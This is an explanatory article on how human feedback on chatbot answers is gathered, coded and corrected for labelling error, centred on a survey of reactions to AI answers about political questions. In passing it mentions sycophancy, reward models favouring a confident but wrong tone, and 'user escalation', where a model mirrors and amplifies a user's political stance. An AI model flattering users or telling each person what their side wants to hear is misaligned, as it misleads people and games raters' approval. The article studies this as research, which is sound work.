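# The reasons people give for disliking AI responses, and what human feedback rewards

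## How raters' judgments and reasons are collected, sorted and checked

Companies that build AI chatbots collect human judgments of their responses to compare models and train new ones. The raters may be paid annotators, survey participants or ordinary users. A rater usually scores a single response or picks the better of two. Some studies also ask for a reason, and people who dislike a response give many, such as that it is one-sided, generic, off-topic, copied or wrong. Researchers sort these comments into a defined list of categories, called a reason taxonomy, and count how often each category occurs.

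Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training on human judgments, makes a chatbot more likely to write the kind of response that raters have favored. Raters may favor things they never mention, such as length or agreement with their own opinions, and training can reinforce those too. Researchers therefore compare raters' stated reasons with inferred features, which are properties of responses that statistically predict raters' choices, whether or not anyone mentions them. Both kinds of evidence contain errors, and the size of the errors depends on how researchers collect and process the judgments.

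### Scores, choices and reward models

Preference data record which response a rater chose out of two or more responses to the same prompt. The simplest record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Datasets may also include rankings, numerical scores, labels for whether a response follows particular rules, or written critiques. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that all are judgments rather than ground truth, because annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

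For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both scores and choices for the same pairs of responses. Annotators first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could declare both responses invalid but not tied, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. The two judgments mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the gap in helpfulness scores. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a forced choice evidently captures differences that a five-point scale misses.

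Developers use either kind of judgment to train a reward model, which scores responses automatically. They start from a language model and add an output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and a response. Training on scores is simple in principle, since developers adjust the model until its numbers come as close as possible to the raters' numbers. Training on choices requires a rule that connects two scores to the probability of a choice, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns every response a positive strength, p, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength, p_A / (p_A + p_B). If each strength equals e^r, where the score r can be any number, then dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

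P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, the chance that the rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and to 95% if A scores three points higher. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing a reward model on pairs left out of training, and not reading its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

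In training, the penalty for each pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). This is about 0.05 if the model scores the chosen response three points higher than the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores it three points lower. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on RewardBench, a test made of response pairs with a known better answer. A model trained on plain choices scored 91.5%, and a model trained on helpfulness scores got 93.0%. A model that learned from the scores first and then from the choices, with strong preferences counting for more, reached 93.7%. These gaps are small, and neither format is clearly better.

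The reward model then scores responses in place of the raters. The chatbot responds to a large set of prompts, and a learning algorithm adjusts it toward responses that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The chatbot therefore tends to show more of any property that raises the score, regardless of why the raters liked the responses that had it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a rater who rewards a confident tone even though the answer is wrong.

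A rater's choice between two responses does not show the reason for it. Suppose a rater prefers A to B, and A is both longer and more accurate. One reward model might give A an extra point for length, another an extra point for accuracy, and a third half a point for each. In every case r_A − r_B equals 1, the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 73%, and the penalty is the same. Only pairs in which the longer response is less accurate could distinguish between these models. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point with the example of secular and traditional values. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the dataset cannot measure a preference between the two, however many raters take part.

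According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually reduce graded ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards the strength of the preference. They also break rankings into pairs. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. One rater's preference for a style of response can therefore affect many pairs, with no record of the reason for it.

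### Ways of obtaining reasons

Researchers who want to know why a rater disliked a response can offer a list of boxes to tick, such as "inaccurate" or "too long". Ticks are easy to collect and need no interpretation, but raters can report only what the list's designers thought of, and a box may prompt a complaint that the rater would not otherwise have raised. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a related method, which asks people which named features they prefer as well as which example. In its illustration, a forager who picks a mushroom for its color and shape may also reveal that weight does not matter to them. An unticked box can be informative in the same way, if the rater read the whole list.

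Ratings on named qualities, like the five in HelpSteer2-Preference, give more detail than ticks, but they tend to correlate with each other. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about AI answers to political questions. Participants rated how far they agreed with seven statements, including that the response was fair, that it included their view and that they could trust the AI. Ratings for every pair of statements correlated positively. Earlier studies of news credibility also found that readers can tell accuracy, fairness and completeness apart as concepts, but that their ratings of the three mostly reflect one general attitude. This suited Stray and colleagues, who wanted a stable measure of approval, but it makes raters' reasons harder to identify, because a low mark for fairness may only mean that the rater disliked the response.

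Free-text questions can bring up complaints that nobody thought to put on a fixed list. Stray and colleagues asked participants what they liked or disliked about each response, and required at least 60 characters. The quality of free-text answers is uneven, however. The annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference wrote about four sentences per comparison on average, but only 53% of their explanations contained the word "because". The method also depends on people knowing why they chose as they did, which experiments have called into question.

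It is also possible to skip the question and work backward from the choices. The method of Movva and colleagues has three steps:

1. They convert each response into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other for every pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses such a list as a few active features, then learns 32 recurring differences between responses. About four of them are active in a typical pair.
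2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the difference in words, for example "uses emojis". A second language model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the labels correlate with its actual values.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

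*Inverse Constitutional AI* pursues the same goal more directly, by looking for a short list of written principles that best enable a language model to reproduce the raters' original choices. Neither method relies on what raters say about themselves, but both find only correlations, so a feature that predicts choices may not be the reason for them.

### Building the list of categories

Free-text comments are of little statistical use until someone sorts them into categories, a step called coding. The categories can come from earlier studies. Wang and colleagues took 24 factors, including politeness, empathy and persuasiveness, from a 2023 study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They checked how often annotators' explanations mentioned each factor. Borrowing a list makes results comparable across studies and lets researchers look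 for reasons they have grounds to suspect, but it won't reveal complaints that the earlier study missed.

Alternatively, researchers build the list of categories from the comments. Coders read a sample, give every complaint a short label, and merge labels that mean the same thing, continuing until new comments stop producing new labels. They then define each category and apply the definitions to the remaining comments. The resulting list fits the comments closely, but it depends on who merged the labels. One team may call a response "generic" where another says it "lacks detail", and then their percentages can't be compared.

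More recently, a language model often drafts the list of reasons. Stray and colleagues drew 200 comments at random from participants who had rated a response very low, and asked GPT-5 to name 10 to 20 common reasons. The reasons had to be distinct, without too much overlap, and described in enough detail to label further comments. The team repeated this on different samples for a total of three runs, grouped the reasons that recurred, and kept the rest, which left 22 reasons for disliking a response. The same procedure on comments about well-liked responses gave 25 reasons for liking one. A smaller model then judged whether each reason was present in each comment. It saw the comment but not the AI response, so that it would not tag flaws the participant had never mentioned.

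Three runs on 200 comments each are likely to catch the common complaints. A complaint that occurs in one comment out of 500 has about a 70% chance of appearing in 600 random comments, but the model would probably have left out a complaint that appeared only once, because the prompt asked for common reasons. Human editors can remove duplicates, but they cannot easily restore what the model left out unless they also read many of the comments themselves.

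### Coverage, overlap and agreement between coders

A taxonomy has good coverage if most comments fit at least one category. Wang and colleagues tried a simple keyword method, taking the 500 most frequent words in the explanations, picking by hand those related to each of their five qualities, and counting the explanations that contained them. Less than 32% of explanations contained a keyword. A low figure can mean that the categories are too narrow or that the coding method misses relevant comments. The method was the main cause here, since annotators have many ways of calling a response helpful without using "help", "useful" or the few other words on the list.

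The opposite danger is that categories overlap. A coder could file the comment "it only gave arguments for one side" under one-sidedness, advocacy, or both. Researchers can check for this by counting how often two categories occur together or, more crudely, by adding up the percentages for all the categories. In Stray and colleagues' count of complaints about ordinary chatbot responses, the 22 shares add up to about 311%, so the average comment received about three tags. Some participants surely had three complaints, but others may have had one complaint that matched three descriptions.

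Agreement between coders shows whether the definitions are clear enough for two people to apply them alike. Raw agreement flatters rare categories, because two coders who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each coder kept the same overall share of "yes" answers but gave them out at random. Take 100 comments and one category:

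| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The coders agree on 90 of the 100 comments, so p_o is 0.90. Each says yes to 15% of comments, so by chance both would say yes 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time and both would say no 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time. These add up to a p_e of 0.745, so kappa is 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61. Kappa can differ even when raw agreement stays at 90% and the 10 disagreements are split evenly. If both coders had said yes to 45 comments and no to 45, kappa would be 0.80. If they had never said yes to the same comment, and both had said no to 90, kappa would be slightly below zero.

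Researchers often treat kappa values above 0.6 as substantial agreement, but this cut-off is a convention. Kappa tends to be lower for rare categories, so an average over a whole taxonomy can hide low values for individual categories. When there are more than two coders or some codes are missing, researchers often use a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha.

Kappa can also measure whether raters agree on which response is better, and the result depends heavily on how the data are filtered. Wang and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair of responses and removed pairs on which even those three were far apart, and to 0.878 after they removed pairs with no clear winner. Because this filtering removed much of the disagreement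 by design, the higher figures do not show how much people agree about AI responses in general.

High agreement does not guarantee correct coding, because two coders may share a misunderstanding, and a language model that codes the same comments twice may repeat its mistakes.

### How coding errors distort prevalence

The prevalence of a reason is the share of a given set of comments to which it applies. Small error rates can distort it badly when the reason is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 comments truly complain that a response was copied. A coder, human or machine, finds 90% of these, which is 18 comments. The same coder wrongly tags 5% of the other 980, which is 49 comments. The result is 67 tagged comments, of which 49, nearly three quarters, are wrong, and a reported prevalence of 6.7% when the truth is 2%. The same coder does much better on common complaints:

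| Comments that truly fit (of 1,000) | Found | Wrongly tagged | Total tagged | Share of tags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 67 | 73% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 135 | 33% |
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 305 | 11% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 475 | 5% |

Errors of this kind also shrink the differences between categories. If one complaint occurs in 4% of comments and another in 1%, this coder would report them at 8.4% and 5.9%. With 22 categories, a 5% rate of false tags produces about one false tag per comment.

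The remedy comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers, and the arithmetic is the same for coding comments. Let θ be the true share of comments that fit, Se the coder's sensitivity (the share of fitting comments that it tags) and Sp its specificity (the share of other comments that it correctly leaves alone). The tagged share p then combines correct and false tags:

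p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the algebra for solving this for θ:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which recovers the true 2%. Lee and colleagues also derive the true share of comments at which the error changes from an overestimate to an underestimate, (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). For this coder it is one third, so the coder overestimates how common a reason is when it applies to fewer than a third of the comments and underestimates it when it applies to more.

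The correction needs Se and Sp, and the only way to get them is to have people code a sample by hand. For rare reasons the sample must be large. If n comments went through the coder, and people checked m₁ comments that fit and m₀ that do not, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

When θ is small, the last term is close to zero and the middle term dominates. With 100 checked comments of each kind, the corrected 2% in the example has a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so the data would be consistent with there being no such complaints. Checking 1,000 non-fitting comments reduces the margin to about two and a half points. For rare reasons, most of the human effort should therefore go into checking non-fitting comments, which are easy to find. Lee and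 colleagues propose a small pilot, with about ten checked examples of each kind, to decide how to divide the remaining checks.

Correcting for a coder's errors can fail even when its error rates are low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort pairs drawn from different reviews of scientific papers into similar and not similar. Against 164 pairs with known answers, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. But whenever it tagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the correction formula gave a negative number, and the researchers had to set the estimate to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes how the estimate becomes very unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to close to 1, because the coder is then doing little better than guessing and the formula's denominator is near zero. A coder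 that tags nothing gives the formula no signal to correct. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that carry out transactions, the check flagged no defects in one batch, although it was known to miss most defects.

The hand-checked sample also has to resemble the full set. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient sample mislead if the coder finds some kinds of material harder than others. For example, a coder tested on long, articulate comments may do worse on ten-word ones. The paper recommends drawing the checked sample from the same population as the full set, by the same random procedure.

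The formula also assumes that people agree on what counts as a fit. Wang and colleagues ran a language model over the same explanations that they had searched for keywords. The keyword search found helpfulness in 11.0% of the explanations, and the language model found it in 77.5%. Keywords certainly miss a great deal, but the model was asked whether the explanation discussed "the helpfulness or understanding of the response(s)", and almost any comparison of two responses could count as doing so. Both methods ranked helpfulness and correctness as the two most common categories and complexity as the least common, but they differed on which of the top two came first. When the definition is this loose, the order of the categories is more reliable than the percentages.

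### Whether reasons predict choices

A taxonomy can pass all these checks and still explain little of what raters reward, so researchers can also test whether its reasons predict choices they held back. Movva and colleagues measured this with AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Averaged over their datasets, their inferred features scored 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that could use anything in the text. A handful of describable features therefore captured about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

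They also compared the features with explanations that some annotators in one dataset had written for their choices. The researchers had not used these explanations to find the features. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features active in the pair, but four inactive features picked at random matched 33.3% of the time. The stated reasons and inferred features clearly overlap, but chance would account for a good part of the 60.4%.

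Some of the mismatch comes from the method. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because the numerical representations they used are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Their features are therefore unlikely to include "wrong", one of the plainest reasons for disliking a response.

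## Survey comments on AI answers to political questions

People who accept the same facts about abortion or gun control may weigh them differently, so an AI answer on these topics cannot be right or wrong in the way an answer to a sum can. People who dislike such answers tend to complain that they are unfair or incomplete. Stray and colleagues collected such complaints in PARETO, a study published in May 2026. They showed four AI answers to each of 7,434 people in the United States, who commented on each answer and gave it seven ratings, for a total of 29,736 comments.

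The study's main purpose was to test "maximum equal approval", a definition of political neutrality that Stray (2025) proposed in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. Under this definition, a neutral answer to a controversial question gets as much approval as possible from both sides, in about equal measure. The ratings measure how close AI answers come to this, and in the comments participants explain what they liked and disliked.

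### What the participants read

The researchers chose 20 issues, among them abortion, deportation, school vouchers and the minimum wage, and took ten questions on each, nearly all of them from Reddit. Some questions were neutral, such as "Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?" Others made the asker's opinion plain, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" Each of the 200 questions received eight answers:

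- Five default answers, one each from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. The prompt asked only for a lightly formatted response of 150 words.
- Two single-side answers, in which GPT-5.4 argued for one position or the other. The prompt told it to state the arguments as facts and not to attribute them to supporters.
- One balanced answer, for which GPT-5.4 condensed the two single-side answers. It wrote a brief opening, a paragraph for each side, of equal length, and a closing paragraph on the trade-offs that took no side. The researchers varied which side came first.

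Participants stated their own position on the issue, then read a question from a stranger on Reddit and imagined that an AI had given the answer below it. Many participants must have disagreed with the person who asked. When a participant complained that an answer ignored "the user", the user was the person who had asked the question on Reddit.

The researchers recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific. Of these, 45% were conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals. Most participants were women, and the average age was 40.

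### Approval and the side an answer took

The main approval scores measure agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". They run from 0 (everyone strongly disagrees) to 1 (everyone strongly agrees), so 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 is equivalent to everyone choosing "agree". The table groups participants by their position on the issue, regardless of how they described their politics.

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
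|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Participants gave an average of about 0.75 to answers that argued their own side and slightly below the midpoint of 0.5 to answers that argued the other. The lower rating suggests at most mild disapproval, even though these answers stated contested opinions as fact. Adding the other side's arguments lowered approval by 0.06 points among people who already agreed with the answer and raised it by 0.21 among people who did not.

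Training on ratings from a mixed group rewards balance only if the chatbot cannot adjust its answers to the individual. If people on both sides rate the same answer and their ratings count equally, the balanced answer averages 0.685, while an answer arguing for either side averages only 0.61. But a chatbot that could tell which side each person was on, and argued for that side, would average about 0.745.

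Average agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" was only 2% lower, or less, for balanced answers than for answers that argued the participant's own side. This suggests that participants object to one-sided answers mainly when they don't share the side taken.

On some issues, balance lowered approval much more. Conservatives' approval of answers about abortion fell by 26% when the answer covered both sides instead of arguing theirs, and liberals' approval of answers about cutting police funding fell by 14%. Even so, each of the 20 issues had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both groups.

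Four of the five default models scored higher with liberals, GPT-5.4 by the widest margin. Grok had nearly equal approval, but mostly because it scored low with both sides, so the definition of neutrality also requires approval to be as high as possible. A neutral answer must lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other answer scores higher with one side without scoring lower with the other. Of the eight kinds of answer tested, the balanced one was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues, and for 12 of those it was also the most evenly approved answer on the frontier. Grok's default answer was on the frontier for one issue.

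Results for the other statements were similar, since all seven correlated moderately to strongly with one another. The correlations were weakest for "This AI response is biased against my view", probably because it was the only statement where agreeing meant disliking the response, and people find reversed statements harder to process. Approval also correlated strongly with trusting the AI and being willing to use it again.

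### The complaints about disliked answers

To find complaints, the researchers averaged each participant's seven ratings of an answer, with the bias rating reversed, and kept comments where the average was 0.25 or lower. A participant who chose the milder negative option every time would average exactly 0.25. More than 2,400 comments qualified, about 8% of the total.

GPT-5 and the researchers used three samples of these comments to draw up the list of 22 reasons described earlier. A smaller model then labeled every low-rated comment. The table shows 16 of the 22 reasons, as percentages of the disliked answers of each type.

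| Reason for disliking the answer | Default | Single-side | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided or unbalanced | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| Oversimplified, lacking nuance | 43% | 39% | 45% |
| Ignored the user's perspective or context | 26% | 24% | 23% |
| Advocated a position instead of analyzing neutrally | 24% | 27% | 22% |
| Inappropriate tone | 17% | 13% | 19% |
| Ignored important context or real-world mechanisms | 17% | 15% | 22% |
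| Misread or did not answer the question | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| Generic or canned | 15% | 12% | 18% |
| Overconfident about contested claims | 14% | 16% | 16% |
| General distrust of AI | 13% | 12% | 16% |
| Unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| No evidence or citations | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Cherry-picked facts | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| False balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Factual errors | 6% | 4% | 4% |
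| Misrepresented opposing views | 5% | 5% | 1% |

One-sidedness is the most common complaint about default and single-side answers, and it ties with oversimplification as the most common complaint about balanced ones. Several other categories are specific forms of one-sidedness, such as advocating a position or cherry-picking facts. One participant thought Claude's default answer on birthright citizenship "seems biased" because it called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". That comment could reasonably go under one-sidedness, advocacy or overconfidence.

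Complaints that an answer misread the question and complaints that it was generic are almost equally common for all three types. The description of a misread question includes giving a "generic" response, so the labeling model may have put many of the same comments in both categories. Adding the two percentages would probably count some complaints twice.

The list has no separate category for copying. It counts plagiarism under general distrust of AI, along with perceived political agendas and past harms, so the 13% for default answers does not show how many people objected to AI reusing other people's work. Some participants may also have distrusted AI before they read the answer. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. When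 the researchers told participants that it was biased against them, this perception rose in both parties, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. A complaint about bias can therefore come from an AI product's reputation as well as from its answer.

Few comments in the table mention factual errors, but the survey gave people little occasion to report them. The researchers deliberately chose questions about values, and none of the rating statements mentioned accuracy. The comment box was directly below statements about whether the answer was fair, biased against the participant's view or inclusive of it, which may have suggested those words to participants. The ratings of these statements also helped determine which comments counted as complaints, since participants who felt that an answer was biased against them would have a lower average. Both features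 probably raise the figure for one-sidedness.

### Shares of disliked answers and shares of all answers

The percentages in the table apply only to disliked answers. By the 0.25 rule, participants disliked 7% of default answers, 14% of single-side answers and 4% of balanced ones. Multiplying a percentage in the table by the matching rate gives the share of all answers of that type that drew both a low rating and the complaint. For one-sidedness in default answers, this is 49% of 7%, or about 3.4%.

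| Complaint, as a share of all answers of the type | Default | Single-side | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided or unbalanced | 3.4% | 8.4% | 1.8% |
| Oversimplified, lacking nuance | 3.0% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Misread or did not answer the question | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Unclear or incoherent | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| False balance | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The ranking of the three types can change depending on whether one counts only disliked answers or all answers. Balanced answers have the highest share of complaints about misread questions among disliked answers, but the lowest among all answers. Stray and colleagues' observation that balanced answers drew more frequent criticism for poor clarity is true only among disliked answers. Across all answers, that complaint was about equally common for each type. A developer choosing between types of answer needs the figures for all answers,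 while those for disliked answers are more useful for deciding what to fix in a balanced answer that someone disliked.

These shares understate how often participants had a complaint. The researchers did not label comments on the roughly 55% of answers with average ratings between 0.25 and 0.75. About 37% of answers averaged 0.75 or more, and 8% averaged 0.25 or less. Participants who gave middling ratings presumably mentioned many flaws, since the survey question asked what they liked "and/or" disliked. The 1.8% for balanced answers is therefore the share that drew both strong dislike and a complaint of one-sidedness, and other participants may have made the same complaint more mildly.

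If participants saw the eight answers to each question about equally often, the rates imply that they disliked roughly 1,300 default answers, 1,040 single-side answers and only 150 balanced ones. The 45% figure for one-sidedness in balanced answers would then represent about 67 comments and have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

### Why an evenly split answer can seem one-sided

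Nearly half the complaints about the balanced answers mention one-sidedness, even though every one of these answers gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length. Research on news offers a possible explanation, which Stray and colleagues also cite. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Lebanon. The students rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in Israel's favor), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group thought the same broadcasts favored the other side.

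Vallone and colleagues found evidence of two causes for the disagreement about bias. First, the groups had different standards of fairness. A person who believes that the facts overwhelmingly support one side will see an even split as a distortion, and may call it biased even while agreeing with others about what it contains. Second, the groups noticed or remembered different content. Pro-Israeli students recalled 16% of the references to Israel as favorable and 57% as unfavorable, while pro-Arab students recalled 42% as favorable and 26% as unfavorable. The groups still disagreed about bias when the researchers held perceived content constant, so different memories could not explain all of the disagreement. Each group also expected the broadcasts to turn neutral viewers against its own side.

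A participant who opposed school vouchers wrote of a balanced AI answer that "There are not two sides of this coin". This person had clearly noticed both sides and objected to the inclusion of one. Another participant might read both sides but remember mainly the one that annoyed them. Either could call the answer "biased", but only the second would be mistaken about what it contained.

Many people do not show this effect. In a telephone survey by Vallone and colleagues before the 1980 US presidential election, 66% of 160 registered voters thought that the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. The researchers also tested reactions to particular articles after the election, when most participants no longer felt strongly about it, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. In the Lebanon study, the students who considered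 themselves most knowledgeable saw the most bias. The few PARETO participants who strongly disliked balanced answers may also have been unusually committed or well informed, but the published results do not test this.

Some of the complaints may have been justified. Even when both sides got paragraphs of the same length, GPT-5.4 may have chosen weak arguments for one of them. Average approval from conservatives and liberals differed by only 0.01, which makes a consistent tilt unlikely, but tilts in opposite directions on different issues could cancel out. A 150-word answer may also leave out trade-offs or credible counterarguments for both sides, which the definition of one-sidedness includes.

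Sorting the complaints by participants' positions would help separate these explanations. If both sides said the same answers were biased against them, hostile perception would be the more likely cause. If nearly all the complaints about an issue came from one side, the answers might really have been tilted. But the survey has too few complaints to compare the two sides on each issue. About 190 people rated balanced answers on each issue, and on average only three or four of them would have both strongly disliked the answer and called it one-sided.

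### False balance

Other participants complained that an answer was too even-handed. In science communication, false balance means presenting a settled question as a debate between two sides, which can weaken public awareness of a scientific consensus. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether language models resort to false balance when a user is skeptical of established science. Contrary to expectation, false balance was not the models' main failure.

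A complaint of false balance means something different in PARETO, where the questions concerned policies such as a carbon tax and avoided matters of fact such as whether the climate is changing. People who make the complaint here usually mean that the opposing position is too harmful or unreasonable to include. Developers cannot satisfy them by making the answer more accurate. Leaving out the opposing position would satisfy them, but the answer would lose the approval that balanced answers get from people who hold that position.

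Stray and colleagues report that participants complained of false balance in 10% of the balanced answers they disliked and 6% of the default ones. The 10% represents only about 15 comments, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The gap in complaints about clarity, 20% against 10%, is less likely to be due to chance.

The researchers attribute the largest losses of approval, such as conservatives' 26% on abortion, to disapproval of any mention of the other side. They argue that the answers could not have been biased because they always gave each side a paragraph. This is plausible, but equal space does not guarantee equally strong arguments. Counting false-balance complaints among conservatives who read the abortion answers would test their explanation more directly.

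### What participants liked

Participants liked answers far more often than they disliked them. Average ratings were at least 0.75 for 37% of default answers, 34% of single-side answers and 42% of balanced answers. The table lists ten of the 25 reasons for liking an answer, as percentages of the liked answers of each type.

| Reason for liking the answer | Default | Single-side | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
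| Clear and concise | 82% | 87% | 72% |
| Respectful, neutral tone | 75% | 78% | 88% |
| Nuanced, acknowledged complexity | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Balanced presentation | 29% | 14% | 66% |
| Expressed the user's viewpoint accurately | 25% | 32% | 16% |
| Agreed with the user | 24% | 36% | 10% |
| Factually accurate, trustworthy | 24% | 26% | 13% |
| Took a reasoned stance | 20% | 26% | 9% |
| Impartial even when disagreeing with the user | 19% | 16% | 40% |
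| Introduced new perspectives | 7% | 8% | 9% |

Participants praised opposite qualities. One liked a default answer from Grok on gun control because it gave its opinion "without trying to sugar-coat it", and another liked a balanced answer on taxing the wealthy because it "did not favor either viewpoint". OpenAI describes the same tension in its announcement of CoVal, a dataset of human judgments on value-sensitive questions whose raters had to weigh neutrality against guidance.

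Some people said they liked an answer because it agreed with them, a reason that appears in 24%, 36% and 10% of the comments on liked answers. The list of dislikes has no equivalent, such as "it disagreed with me". The closest reason listed is that the answer ignored the user's perspective, which also covers assuming bad faith or dismissing the question's premise. Yet participants rated answers on their own side about 0.27 points higher than answers on the other side. Some people who disliked an opposing answer because they disagreed with it probably wrote that it was one-sided, which it also was. GPT-5 or the human editors may also have counted open statements of disagreement as complaints about one-sidedness when they drew up the list.

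OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* sets out five kinds of bias, which the company derived from patterns in its models' responses. Asymmetric coverage, the expression of political opinions as the model's own, and language that dismisses the user's viewpoint all have close counterparts among the raters' 22 complaints. Another of the five is user escalation, in which a model mirrors the political stance in a question and amplifies it. None of the complaints resembles this, and the closest match is a reason raters gave for liking an answer. Developers who rely on raters' complaints to find political bias would probably miss user escalation.

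The choice of denominator also affects the results for praise. Participants praised clarity and conciseness less often when commenting on balanced answers they liked, but they liked more of the balanced answers. About 30% of all answers of each type were rated highly and praised for clarity. About 9% of all default answers, 12% of single-side answers and 4% of balanced answers were rated highly and praised for agreeing with the user.

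### Errors in the labels and limits of the survey

Stray and colleagues do not report comparing the model's labels with human coding, so the labels' error rates are unknown. The first version of the paper, dated May 28, 2026, calls the labeling model GPT-5-mini in the main text but GPT-5.4-mini in the appendix.

Some of the percentages suggest that the model applied too many labels. The shares for the 25 reasons for liking default answers add up to about 492%, so the average comment received nearly five labels, although the survey required only 60 characters, or roughly a dozen words. The comment about taxing the wealthy, which also called the answer "short and to the point", gave two reasons in 14 words. According to the labels, three quarters of the people who liked a default answer mentioned its respectful, neutral tone, which is hard to believe. The model may have applied that label to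 comments that were merely positive.

Single-side answers provide a rough check on the labels, because they contained only one side's arguments. The labeling model still found complaints of false balance in 7% of the comments on disliked single-side answers, though even a small rate of false labels could produce this figure. It also found praise for balanced presentation in 14% of the comments on liked ones. That may be another error, or participants may have thought that an answer on their own side was balanced, as their fairness ratings would suggest.

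The list of complaints also came mostly from comments on default and single-side answers. Only about 6% of the low-rated comments were on balanced answers, so a random sample of 200 would include about 12 of them, and the three samples together would include about 36. A complaint specific to balanced answers could easily be missing from the list.

None of the 22 complaints concerns length or formatting, but the study's design made such complaints unlikely. The researchers limited answers to about 150 words and removed bold type, italics and large headings to separate approval of an answer's politics from approval of its presentation. The word limit may also have encouraged complaints about oversimplification, because fitting four paragraphs into 150 words left only about 40 words for each side of a balanced answer. A longer answer might have seemed less shallow but drawn other complaints.

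The researchers released the questions, the answers in raw and displayed form, and the participants' ratings. They also screened the comments for details that might identify someone. With comments matched to ratings and positions, other researchers could check a sample of labels by hand and count how often people on each side made each complaint.

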